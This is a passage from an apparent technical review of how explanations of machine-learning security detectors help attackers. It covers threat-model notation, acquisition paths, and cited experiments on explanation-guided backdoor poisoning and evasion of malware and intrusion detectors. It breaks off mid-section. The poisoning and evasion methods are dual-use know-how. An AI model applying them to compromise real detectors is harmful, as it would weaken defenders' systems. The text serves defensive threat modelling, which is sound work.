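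Influencing an explanation is generally harder than reading one. Anyone who controls a file has some effect on its explanation, but steering the explanation precisely takes more access. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications from up to March 2024. Most attacks that altered explanations assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, so the attacker would probably be a developer or another insider. Attacks that only read explanations to improve another attack needed less access, and Pachl and colleagues considered them more feasible.

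The usual terms hide these differences. Oksuz and colleagues point out that "black-box" can describe an attacker who sees only predicted labels, one who also receives a counterfactual with each label, or one who receives the model's full gradient. The last attacker can recover every weight of a linear model from a single gradient, but "white-box" would also be wrong here because it implies direct access to the parameters. "Gray-box" covers too many situations to specify what the attacker can read.

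Two other works reach a similar conclusion. Sánchez Collado's dissertation, *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2026), calls explainability a "security-relevant interface", meaning a point of contact between the model and an attacker. *Survey on Explainability-Weaponising Adversarial Attack Vectors against Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses almost the same phrase. It covers work from 2020 to 2025 and sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and the part that explanations play. Evasion dominates that literature, with less work on poisoning and model extraction. The review by Oksuz and colleagues leaves evasion out, so the two reviews complement each other.

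This evidence comes from laboratories rather than from known incidents, and little of it concerns security tools. Sánchez Collado surveyed 34 papers on attacks against machine learning in smart grids and found only one that used explanations, a paper that Sánchez Collado had co-written. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and labelled the data of only one, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, as security data. Some attackers can obtain explanations, but for a particular detector there may be none who can, in which case the modeller should record that and the reason.

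### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues sort attacks by acquisition path, the route by which the attacker obtains the explanation. They identify five:

1. **Released by the target.** The attacker submits an input, and the deployed service returns an explanation along with the verdict. A malware author could do this with an online scanner that lists the suspicious features of each file.
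2. **Derived by the attacker.** The service returns only verdicts or scores, and the attacker works out an explanation from them. One way is to run LIME on the service's answers. Another is to train a surrogate model and explain that instead. Switching off the service's own explanations does not close this path.
3. **Disclosed through someone else's report.** A legitimate user receives an explanation, and the attacker later steals it, intercepts it or finds it where the user shared it. In an attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker first sends inputs of their own to a service to learn how inputs and explanations correspond. The attacker then uses a report about another customer to reconstruct that customer's private input.
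4. **Privileged access.** The attacker uses material from training or debugging that a public service would not return. Cohen and colleagues, for example, used self-influence, a measure of how strongly a training record affects the model's result on that same record. Calculating it requires access to the model and its training process, so the likely attacker is a dishonest employee, a contractor or an intruder on a development server.
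5. **Published global artifact.** The owner releases a simplified model or a set of rules that explains the detector as a whole. Once others have copied it, the owner can neither recall it nor limit how often they consult it.

Attackers can obtain explanations from the same method in different ways. They can get SHAP values from the target, calculate the values themselves or take them from a stolen report. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues do not label any method "end-user" or "owner-only". Similarly, a team should not mark SHAP as safe just because only its analysts use it today.

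Oksuz and colleagues classify 21 of the 25 studies as ones in which the target releases at least some of the explanations. Most of the evidence therefore concerns services that release explanations, whereas many detectors show theirs only to staff. The five paths also come from research on confidentiality. They apply to evasion and poisoning too, since attackers with those goals must also obtain the explanation, but the success rates may not carry over.

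### A six-part description of the attacker

To replace the single label, Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack setting with six entries:

T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

In an invented example, a ransomware author opens a free account on a security company's website, where anyone can upload a file. The site returns "malicious" or "benign" and, for each file it labels malicious, the five features with the highest SHAP values.

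| Part | Meaning | The ransomware author |
|---|---|---|
| G | Goal, and the asset under attack | To copy the detector and test new ransomware on the copy; the asset is the model |
| K_M | Knowledge of the model | Knows that the detector inspects files without running them, but not its algorithm, parameters or training data |
| O | Prediction output | The label only, with no score |
| A_E | How the attacker acquires explanations | The target releases them: five features and their SHAP values for each malicious file |
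| K_D | Other data and knowledge | 3,000 old malware samples and ordinary programs from public collections |
| Q | Number of queries, and whether the attacker can adapt them | 100 files a day, each chosen after seeing the earlier answers |

A conventional threat model might call this person a black-box attacker with query access, which would also describe an attacker on a site that gave no explanations. In the six-part version, removing the explanations changes only the fourth row, so a tester can compare the two attackers fairly. Other differences are just as easy to record, such as the larger query budget of an author with ten accounts or a former employee's greater knowledge of the model.

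Oksuz and colleagues designed the description for attacks on confidentiality, so it has no entry for whether the attack produces a working file or connection, which is a gap for security tools. If the ransomware author later attempts evasion, the modeller should add that entry from Rosenberg and colleagues' list of seven characteristics.

The modeller also needs to name three roles. The caller requests the explanation, the data subject is the person or organisation whose record it explains, and the adversary misuses it. On the scanning site, the ransomware author fills all three roles.

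In the accounts office, the person who requests an explanation, the person it concerns and the person who reads it may all be different. For example, an analyst may request an explanation of an alert about an employee's laptop, and an intruder who has broken into the ticket system may read it. A limit on queries would slow the ransomware author but would not protect the employee, whose privacy depends on who can open the ticket. An explanation that reveals nothing useful about the detector would still show that the employee's laptop sent 900 megabytes at 03:12.

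Roles can also change during an attack. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the adversary is the caller while practising on their own records, but is neither the caller nor the data subject when working on the stolen report.

### An inventory of explanations by stage

A team needs to know which explanations it produces before it can assign paths and roles. Many are by-products that nobody decided to publish. The inventory below draws on the uses of explanations that Nadeem and colleagues found in security research, and adds the likely readers and paths for an ordinary organisation.

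| Stage | What arises | Who normally sees it | Most likely path to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | No explanations of a new model yet, but the reference data that SHAP will need | Designers | Privileged access |
| Feature extraction | Rankings of features by importance | Designers | Privileged access |
| Training and testing | SHAP summary plots, simplified decision trees, explanations of errors | Designers, testers, contractors | Privileged access, or publication in a paper |
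| Deployment: live output | Dashboards, warnings to end users, explanations in a service's responses | Analysts, customers, users | Release by the target |
| Deployment: stored output | Alert reports, tickets, screenshots, rule sets | Analysts, managers, outside support staff | Someone else's report |
| Monitoring | Lists of features that have drifted, reviews of false alarms | Analysts and designers | Someone else's report, or privileged access |
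| Retraining | Old explanations kept with new labels, comparisons of the old and new models | Designers | Privileged access |
| Audit, at any stage | Files that document how the model reaches its verdicts | Auditors, regulators, system integrators | Someone else's report |

Debugging plots deserve more care than they usually get, because designers make them to find a model's weaknesses. Nadeem and colleagues demonstrated this on CTU-13, a public dataset of network flows that includes traffic from botnet-infected machines. They trained an ensemble of decision trees and examined it with SHAP. The summary plot showed that the model relied heavily on each flow's start time and source port, both quirks of how the dataset was recorded. When the researchers moved one benign flow's start time back by four weeks, the model's rating changed from malicious with 65% probability to benign with 94% probability.

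An attacker can choose a source port but cannot backdate traffic by four weeks. The plot that prompts a designer to remove a feature would therefore also show an attacker what to change, for as long as the old model stays in service. Replacing it may take some time, because removing the features seems at first to make the model worse. Without the two features, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign flows) fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. Nadeem and colleagues still regard this as an improvement because the model would not have achieved the higher figure on real traffic.

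Explanations of errors can reveal a weakness even more directly. In the same experiment, the model missed a malicious flow largely because the flow went to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote desktop connections. In the training data, most traffic to that port came from benign machines. Anyone who found this explanation in a project folder would learn of a port where the detector might miss an attack.

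Once a model is deployed, its explanations can reach the public. Several Android security tools show users why they have blocked an app, citing the permissions it requests or its network traffic. Some phishing detectors mark the suspicious logo on a web page or characters in its address. An attacker can install such a tool, test an app or page against it and read the same warning as any other user. Dashboards for security analysts have fewer readers but give more detail, such as the one Sopan and colleagues built, which shows the approximate decision path behind each alert and a list of important features.

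Some systems store a detector's whole logic in one place. Mahdavifar and colleagues extracted rules from a trained neural network and put them into an expert system, a program that applies the rules and shows analysts which ones it used. An attacker who obtained a copy of the rule file would get much the same information as from a published global artifact, even if the owner never meant to publish the rules.

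Sánchez Collado expects operators of critical infrastructure to produce more explanations for compliance, and notes that outside auditors and system integrators (the companies that connect a customer's equipment) may then have access to them. The explanations may be less well protected on an auditor's laptop or in a supplier's shared folder than on the operator's own network.

Research papers are of limited help in filling in the "who sees it" column. Of the 75 security studies that Nadeem and colleagues classified, 17 did not specify who the explanations were for, and another six treated designers and users as the same people. A team has to ask its own staff who sees the explanations, and should cover exports, backups and screenshots as well as the official dashboard.

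The list also needs an update whenever someone adds an explanation feature to an existing detector. Pachl and colleagues argue that adding explanations calls for a new risk assessment. They recommend starting before anyone writes code, by specifying which explanation each audience needs, so that the finished system discloses no more than that.

### Three objections

Explanations produced for analysts often stay inside the organisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that intrusion detection systems are not designed for outsiders to query. Most of the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed rely on explanations released by the target, so few would work unchanged against a detector whose output only the organisation's analysts can see.

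An intrusion detector exists partly to catch people who are already inside, and an intruder who steals an analyst's password can read the explanation of every alert that the intrusion has triggered so far. Explanations also reach people outside the company when it hires another firm to watch its alerts, or attaches a report to a support request it sends to a supplier. A claim such as "only our twelve analysts can see this" is therefore an assumption that belongs in the threat model, where a reviewer can check it against the list of accounts that can open the dashboard. Such a claim is false for a malware scanner that runs on customers' machines and explains its warnings, because the customers can read the explanations.

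One could also object that attackers can compute explanations themselves, so the detector's own explanations add nothing. The backdoor attackers that He and colleagues describe computed their own. The same difficulty applies to Sánchez Collado's dissertation. One of its main concerns is that operators may have to share explanations with outsiders, but in its general attack procedure the attacker queries the model, computes explanations and then optimises the attack. Experiments that follow this procedure can show that explanations are useful to attackers, but they are weaker evidence that sharing explanations is dangerous.

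The objection is a good reason to rate the added risk of release as low when the attacker already has the model. It is weaker for an outsider, who needs enough queries to estimate an explanation and gets only an approximation. When Yan and colleagues copied image classifiers, for instance, explanations the attacker derived gave only part of the advantage.

An attacker normally needs to have an input in order to explain it. A ransomware author can run LIME on their own ransomware, but not on a file that a stranger uploaded. Zhao and colleagues partly got around this for images by constructing substitute explanations when the target released none. Still, a stolen report usually contains information that an outsider could not have calculated.

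The third objection draws on a long-standing security principle that a system should remain secure even when attackers know how it works. Sánchez Collado applies it to smart grids, arguing that operators should not rely on the secrecy of their code. On this view, a team that worries about leaked explanations is trying to protect a weak detector by hiding it.

Leaving explanations out of the threat model relies on secrecy far more than including them does, because it tacitly assumes that no attacker will ever read them. Including them lets a tester check whether the detector still works against an attacker who has the explanations. If it does not, the team has found a weakness in the detector, and hiding the explanations would only postpone the problem.

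The principle also concerns a system's design rather than the data that passes through it. An explanation of one employee's traffic records what that employee did, so restricting access to it is no more "security by obscurity" than restricting access to the traffic log. Listing a risk does not commit anyone to withholding explanations. Pachl and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful enough for organisations to keep using them despite the risks.

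### Whether real attackers would bother

The most practical objection is that criminals have easier methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made this case in 2023 in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a collaboration between industry and academia. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense* concludes that the most practical attacks on intrusion detection are simple changes made blindly, without queries or any knowledge of the model. The phishing pages described earlier are consistent with this objection.

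Real attackers apparently manage without computing gradients, so they may not need SHAP values either. But computing a gradient takes access to the model and some mathematical skill, while an attacker can read "upload size: +0.48" in a stolen ticket without either, because the defender's software has already done the calculation. The evidence on gradients is therefore a strong reason to doubt that attackers will work out explanations from scratch, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will use ones they steal.

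*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers how an attacker might work without gradients. The attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever one works best, a technique related to fuzzing in software testing. An explanation could shorten that search by suggesting where to start, though it may not help much if the detector is so weak that random changes soon succeed.

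The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone at the victim organisation would have to recognise the attack. In most logs, an intruder who had read an explanation would look like one who had guessed well. Staff may also not be looking for attacks on machine learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals and found that concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. Their sample of 12 people is too small to support much on its own, but they also cite larger interview studies. In one of these, Boenisch and colleagues spoke to 72 participants and concluded that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats. None of this is evidence that the attacks are happening.

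Reports from late 2026 about attackers using AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves, mostly support the objection. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. At the start of November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that incidents might rise sharply, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

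Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do. If even automated attackers succeed with old flaws and exposed passwords, few have a reason to study a detector's explanations.

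However, those same passwords can also give access to explanations. An agent that logs in with an analyst's credentials may reach the ticket system and the explanations in its stored reports without using any technique from machine-learning research.

AI agents could also reduce the effort that the more laborious paths require. Attackers have little reason to train a surrogate model or read thousands of old reports while something easier works, but an agent could do either for them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient while leaving their goals largely unchanged. In December the agency went further, writing in a post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. This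 is compatible with its earlier statement that the attacks were not novel, because attackers can become far more capable while still exploiting familiar weaknesses.

For most detectors, stolen passwords, unpatched software and crude evasion should rank above any attack that depends on explanations. The ranking is less clear for a public scanner that explains each verdict and accepts unlimited uploads, because attackers get the explanations for free. Each threat-model entry should state how an attacker could obtain the explanations and how strong the evidence for the attack is. The team should revisit the entry whenever the detector changes or the money or effort needed for an attack changes.

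## Explanations that help an attacker poison or evade a detector

An attacker who wants to poison or evade a detector has to decide which features to change. A detector may use hundreds of features, many with little effect on its output, and every failed attempt takes time and may raise an alert. A feature attribution shortens the search by ranking the features. In most experiments that compared the two strategies, attackers who followed such a ranking did better than those who chose features at random, but the advantage varied widely, and in some tests there was none.

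Most of these experiments change a detector's input values. Few show that the altered traffic would still serve its purpose or that the altered program would still run. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker computes the explanations instead of using the defender's.

### Choosing the trigger for a backdoor

In 2021, Severi, Meyer and colleagues introduced explanation-guided backdoors for malware detectors in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. They started from the constraint that attackers can submit files but can't choose the labels, which rules out submitting malware marked "benign".

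The attacker submits harmless programs that all carry the same trigger, a fixed combination of values for a few features. The company correctly labels these programs benign, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. Malware that carries the trigger can then get past the detector.

The attack depends on a good choice of trigger. If the detector does not use the chosen features, it will not learn the association. SHAP values collected over many files show which features the detector relies on, and they also help the attacker choose values for those features. The attacker can pick rare values, for which the detector has little other training evidence, or values already typical of benign files, which make the poisoned files harder to spot.

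Besides the SHAP values, the attacker needs to be able to add files to the training data and set the chosen features without breaking a program. Severi and colleagues tested the attack on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. For Windows they used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training files, and typically poisoned about 1% (6,000) of them. The strongest versions of the attack got most of the malware carrying the trigger past the detector and barely affected its accuracy on ordinary files.

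They also wrote a tool that inserts a trigger into a Windows program without breaking it. The attack is weaker this way because an attacker can set far fewer features than by editing feature values directly, but it remains a threat in problem space.

The attackers in this work calculated the SHAP values themselves, from the detector or from a surrogate model. A scanner that lists the top five features for every uploaded file would spare them much of that effort, because they could average the lists from a few thousand uploads to get a rough ranking of the features the detector relies on.

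### Poisoning a power-quality model

Sánchez Collado tested a cruder kind of poisoning that adds noise to the training data without using a trigger. The first target was a neural network that monitors electricity supply. Although it isn't a security tool, an attacker could have a similar reason to stop it from detecting disturbances. The network reads 640 values from each signal and assigns the signal to one of 17 classes, one for normal signals and 16 for disturbances. Before the attack, it classified 98.15% of test signals correctly.

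The attacker ranks the 640 features with SHAP, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs. The attacker then adds random noise to the 160 highest-ranked features, and the model is retrained on the result. For comparison, Sánchez Collado added the same noise to 160 randomly chosen features.

The experiment measured the success of both indiscriminate and targeted poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make the model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause one kind of error, in this case labelling a disturbance as normal.

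| Features with added noise | Number of features | Accuracy on clean signals | Disturbances labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.15% | 26 |
| Chosen at random | 160 | 69.45% | 1,063 |
| Top features for SHAP | 160 | 79.73% | 1,056 |
| Top features for LRP | 160 | 47.82% | 189 |
| Top features for LIME | 160 | 38.88% | 141 |
| Top features for both SHAP and LRP | 43 | 97.05% | 276 |
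| Top features for both SHAP and LIME | 39 | 96.42% | 227 |

For indiscriminate poisoning, LIME and LRP gave the attacker a clear advantage over random choice, while SHAP did worse than random. A threat model should therefore name the explanation method and not assume that every explanation helps an attacker.

In targeted poisoning, random noise caused as many of the attacker's intended errors as noise guided by SHAP did. This is probably largely because transients, which are brief spikes, resemble normal signals more than the other disturbances do. An attacker who wanted to hide transients would not need an explanation, because in one run with random noise the model labelled all 1,425 transients in the test set as normal. These made up most of the 1,738 intended errors in that run.

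Sánchez Collado emphasises stealth more. Adding noise to the 43 features that SHAP and LRP agreed on lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, which a maintenance team might overlook, yet the number of disturbances labelled normal rose from 26 to an average of 276. However, the spread between runs (±372) was larger than that average. Adding noise to the 39 features that SHAP and LIME agreed on gave a steadier result, 227 ± 135. Neither set has a control of matching size, because the random test always used 160 features, so noise in any 40 features might have had much the same effect.

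All of these experiments took place in feature space, which matters less for poisoning than for evasion because someone who can edit the stored training data does not need real equipment to produce the altered signals. But the experiments limit the number of features changed and not the number of records, so they imply an attacker with broad write access to the training data, who could do a great deal of harm without SHAP.

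### Poisoning intrusion detectors in a substation

Sánchez Collado ran the same kind of attack on two intrusion detectors for electrical substations, both random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One detector reads Sampled Values (SV) messages, which carry current and voltage measurements, and the other reads messages in MMS, a protocol for monitoring and control. In the targeted version, the attacker wants the detector to label attacks as normal traffic.

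The dissertation's clearest evidence that explanations help a poisoner comes from the SV detector. Without poisoning, the detector classified 81 attack messages as normal. Adding noise to eight random features raised the number to 97, and adding noise to the eight features that SHAP ranked highest raised it to 194. The results barely varied over five runs. Accuracy fell only from 99.53% to 99.03%, so a team that monitors accuracy alone could miss the attack.

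However, when the attacker merged the lists from two explanation methods, again with a limit of eight features, the detector still missed about 80 attacks, no more than with clean data. The benefit to the attacker evidently depends on details of the selection that the experiment does not explain.

The MMS detector labelled no attacks as normal, whichever features the attacker chose. The poisoning failed as an indiscriminate attack against both detectors, since neither lost more than about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Adding random noise to fields such as network addresses would produce messages that no device could send, so these results apply only to an attacker who can edit the training data directly.

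Two further attacks, both indiscriminate, come closer to problem space. The first manipulates the substation's clock, because explanations showed that the SV detector relied heavily on timestamps. Substations often take their time from navigation satellites, whose signals an attacker can imitate with a radio transmitter. Earlier researchers had done this to a commercial time server in a laboratory, and Sánchez Collado used their measurements to set the limits of what was feasible.

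| Change to the clock | Detector's accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 99.52% |
| A sudden shift of up to a few minutes | 97.78% |
| A steady drift of about 50 nanoseconds per second | 93.30% |
| A slow drift of about 1 microsecond per hour | 97.71% |

The shifts are physically realistic, but Sánchez Collado applied them to recorded timestamps rather than capturing new traffic under a spoofed clock. The attack also altered 68,303 of 84,000 training records (81%). The experiment does not show what the explanations added, since an engineer could probably guess without them that a detector for time-sensitive messages depends on timing.

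The second attack targets a detector for S7, a protocol used by Siemens industrial controllers. The attacker intercepts traffic between a controller and its control station, and knows from an insider which features the detector uses. The attacker can't see the detector's verdicts but can watch whether the operators respond to an incident, for example by restarting a server. The attacker uses these observations to label traffic and train a surrogate model.

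When applied to the surrogate, SHAP, LRP and LIME all gave a high rank to one byte pattern at the end of packets. The pattern belonged to a harmless request to read a value, so the detector had learned a coincidence. While the defenders collect new training data, the attacker replays genuine read requests that end in this pattern.

A 1% increase in the pattern's frequency lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.86% to 92.39%, a 3% increase lowered it to 70.06%, and a 5% increase lowered it to 68.44%. A detector that flagged every example as an attack would have been nearly as accurate, because about 62% of the examples in the dataset contained attacks.

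This is the dissertation's most realistic poisoning attack. The packets are valid, reading a value does not disturb the plant, and the attacker never has to open the training data. The attacker also needs no explanation from the defender. However, the dissertation does not compare this attack with one that replays common packets without consulting an explanation, so it does not isolate the explanation's contribution.

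### Changing one field in a network flow

Evasion attacks target the detector once it is in service. *When Explanations Help Attackers*, a paper by Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues for the 2026 IFIP Networking conference, tested how effectively a single change to network traffic could evade a neural-network detector. The detector reads six fields from each of the first ten packets of a flow, including packet length, direction and time to live (TTL), the number of network hops a packet may make before routers discard it. It classified the test traffic almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 99.96%.

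They calculated SHAP values for 100 malicious flows and took the median for each of the 60 inputs. The TTL of the fourth packet ranked first. They then took 100 different malicious flows and tried the three top-ranked inputs one at a time, changing each in small steps until the verdict flipped. Changing the fourth packet's TTL flipped the verdict for 94 of the flows. Changing either of the other two inputs did not flip it for the remaining six.

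In the comparison, the attacker tried up to three randomly chosen inputs per flow and succeeded on 54% of flows. The difference of 40 percentage points is large, but the random attacker had few tries, and many inputs worked. Changing the TTL of almost any early packet usually flipped the verdict, as did changing the TCP window size, which limits how much data the other side can send. If tries were independent and all flows equally vulnerable, 54% success after three tries would imply about 92% after ten. On that rough estimate, the explanation saves the attacker several attempts but does not enable an attack that was otherwise impossible.

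Reducing the number of attempts can still matter, because an intruder whose first failure triggers an alert may not get ten attempts. But the attacker in this experiment needs the model itself to calculate the SHAP values, and its predictions to know when to stop. Someone with a private copy of the model can make as many attempts as they like.

The altered traffic would probably still work, because senders choose the TTL of their own packets and a higher value does not stop a packet from arriving. Mangiacapre and colleagues did not report sending any altered packets, however. In an ordinary TCP connection, the fourth packet usually comes from the side that opened the connection, which is often the attacker. The second packet is the server's reply, so an attacker who opened the connection could not make some of the other successful changes. A simple check would also detect a flow in which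 one packet has a very different TTL from its neighbours.

The detector's dependence on TTL may come from a quirk of the data, like the start times in Nadeem and colleagues' botnet experiment. Most benign traffic in the dataset had a TTL of 128 in the fourth packet, and no malicious traffic did. Operating systems set different initial TTLs, and Windows usually uses 128, so the detector may have learned to recognise the machines that launched the attacks in the test network.

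In *Minimal but Lethal*, Siqueira, Lui and colleagues attack a hospital detector using a dataset of 16,318 records that combines network features with patients' measurements such as heart rate. They assume that an insider, such as an administrator or contractor, leaks the model and its training data. Changing just one feature, chosen using explanations, reduced the detector's F1 score from 99% to 0% for attacks that alter data, and from 81% to 12% for spoofing attacks.

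These changes are also in feature space, and in medical data the feature an attacker would change to evade detection may be the one the attack falsified. If an attacker falsifies a patient's heart rate and the detector flags the unusual value, changing it back would evade the detector but also undo the attack. A threat modeller should check whether an attacker could change the feature an explanation points to without removing the harm.

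### A detector with only six features

Sánchez Collado tests evasion of two detectors for Modbus, another industrial protocol. One is a random forest and the other is a support vector machine (SVM), which here separates normal from malicious traffic with a linear boundary. The attacker fully knows both detectors and changes only the two features that matter most to each, the Modbus address and the message length.

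| Attack in the traffic | Detector | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | SVM | 94.8% | 0% |
| Denial of service | Random forest | 94.8% | 1% |
| Data modification | SVM | 88.9% | 0% |
| Data modification | Random forest | 88.9% | 100% |

In the last row, the same change hid every data-modification attack from the SVM but made the random forest catch all of them. An attacker facing both detectors would have done better to leave that traffic unchanged.

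In a follow-up test, Sánchez Collado changed every possible pair of features by the same amount. The most damaging pair was also the one SHAP ranked highest, which supports using SHAP as a guide. But the detector's six features form only 15 pairs, so an attacker who can test changes could quickly find the best pair without SHAP. A ranking helps an attacker far more against a detector that uses hundreds of features.

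This attack is the least likely of the network attacks to work on a real system. A Modbus address specifies which of a device's stored values to read or write. The experiment shifted the address by up to 59.3% of its observed range, so the command could act on the wrong value or the device could reject it. Changing the message length would also require a matching change in the header. Sánchez Collado calls the experiment a feature-space baseline and does not present it as a working exploit.

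### Evasion without access to the model

The attacks on Modbus, hospital and flow detectors all assume that the attacker has the model. *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, an earlier paper by Okada, Jmila and colleagues, also assumed white-box access. It used explanations to find the features that matter for detection, then changed the traffic itself instead of the extracted numbers. The attack in their 2025 paper, *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, needs no internal details of the model, and they ran it in a real network against several intrusion detectors.

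They report high evasion rates with the traffic's malicious function intact. Siqueira and colleagues, who adapted the method for their hospital detector, give the range as 95.7% to 100%. The original study is the strongest evidence of explanation-guided evasion for someone modelling threats to a network detector, because the attacker is more realistic than in the white-box studies and the attack works in problem space.

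The study is weaker evidence about the explanations themselves. According to Siqueira and colleagues, it did not compare its attack with a conventional one, so a high evasion rate could partly reflect detectors that are easy to fool by any method. Mangiacapre and colleagues add that the study covers a limited set of attack strategies. Any such attack also requires seeing the intrusion detector's verdicts, which most intruders cannot do.

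Other work suggests that explanations help black-box attackers mainly by reducing the number of queries they need. Siqueira and colleagues describe MEAttack, which trains a local model, explains it and uses the explanation to choose changes to the input. It needed 2.6 to 4.2 times fewer queries than an established black-box attack. The tests included images of handwritten digits, so the figures may not carry over to network traffic or programs. A reduction of this size would still matter against a service that limits or charges for queries.

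Most of this research uses attributions, although a counterfactual seems to be a more direct guide for an attacker. Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactual methods in black-box attacks, including one that evaded antivirus software, but the attacker still has to build a working file that matches the counterfactual.

### Where to put the changes in a program

An explanation of a malware detector's output can show an attacker where to change a file. In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors*, Aryal, Gupta and colleagues attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program. They calculated a SHAP value for each byte and added up the values for each part of the file. They then placed new bytes in a chosen part and used an optimisation procedure to adjust those bytes so that the detector would rate the file as less likely to be malware.

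The most direct test divided large sections of each program into blocks of 4,096 bytes. The attacker placed the new bytes in the first block, the block with the lowest total SHAP value, or the block with the highest. Each total added up the absolute SHAP values, regardless of whether they pointed towards malware or away from it, because only their size turned out to matter.

| Section of the program | First block | Lowest-ranked block | Highest-ranked block |
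|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 27% evaded | 18% evaded | 57% evaded |
| Changeable data | 31% evaded | 10% evaded | 36% evaded |
| Constants | 39% evaded | 12% evaded | 49% evaded |
| Resources, such as icons | 23% evaded | 19% evaded | 38% evaded |

The highest-ranked block was the best choice in every section. Compared with choosing the first block, following the explanation doubled the success rate in the code section but added less than five percentage points in the changeable data. Comparing against the lowest-ranked block makes the advantage look larger, but that is a poor baseline because no attacker would deliberately choose the worst place.

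The attacker needed a separate explanation for each file. SHAP values averaged over 500 malware samples did not reliably describe an individual sample, because programs differ in size and layout. In the network-flow experiment, by contrast, a ranking from one set of flows worked on another. A leaked global explanation may therefore help against a detector that uses a fixed list of features but be of little use against one that reads raw bytes.

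Whether the altered program still works depends on where the bytes go. The highest evasion rate in the study, 76%, came from overwriting a header that Windows needs to load the program, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the file. For the four sections in the table, they used a technique from their earlier work that adds unused space inside a section, along with code designed to preserve the program's behaviour. They do not report running the altered malware to check that it still works.

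The attack also requires full access to MalConv to compute the SHAP values and run the optimisation. An attacker with that access could look for promising locations using the model's gradients alone. Aryal and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work.

### One change for every flow

An attacker may not have time to prepare a separate change for each flow. A universal perturbation is a single change, calculated in advance, that the attacker applies to all malicious traffic. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one against intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct decisions.

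Their basic attack uses no explanations. It searches for a change that pushes malicious flows well past the detector's decision boundary, so that the same change also works on similar flows. The explanation comes in afterwards and redistributes the change among the features. They use Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based attribution method:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i between x′ and x

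Here x is the flow, x′ is a reference input, and the gradient is of the detector's "benign" score. The attack averages the attributions over 10,000 flows and turns them into weights. For three features with attributions of 1, 0 and −1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first feature gets the largest share of the change. Rescaling then keeps the total size of the change within a fixed limit.

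Explanations made a modest difference. They improved the attack by about 10% when the attacker could make only small changes. They added little at medium sizes, although one version gained about 5% at one point, and helped again at large sizes. Even without explanations, the basic attack made the detector miss 72% of malicious flows when changes were limited to a medium size.

The method also favours explanations by design. It calculates the change with and without the explanation, then keeps the version that uses the explanation only if it makes the detector miss at least as many attacks in the training data as the other version. This discards explanations that mislead the attacker, so the reported gains are for an attacker who can test both versions first.

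Zhang and colleagues took more care than most to keep the changed numbers plausible for a real flow. Their attack can change only five features: the number of packets in each direction, the amount of data in each direction, and the duration. It then recalculates eight features that depend on these, such as packets per second. Ranking the features helps less when there are so few to choose from, which may help explain the modest gains.

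Even so, the results remain in feature space, because nobody sent the altered flows over a network. The attack leaves all other features fixed, including some that would change in practice. For example, if an attacker adds packets without lengthening the connection, the average gap between packets must shrink. Some of the features the attack may change count traffic from the other end of the connection, which an attacker controls only if they run both ends, as when they send stolen data to their own server.

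The main experiments assume the attacker has full access to the detector. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues created the basic perturbation on one model and found that it also worked on others. They did not include the explanation-guided version in that test, so the results do not show whether its extra gain would also transfer.

### When the explanation and the evasion disagree

All of these attacks assume that changing the features an explanation ranks highly will fool the detector. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, examined how well this assumption holds. They first evaded seven malware detectors and one handwritten-digit classifier without using explanations. Then they explained each model's verdict on the altered inputs and checked whether the features they had changed pushed the verdict in the intended direction.

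For a malware detector, their two main measures come down to simple fractions:

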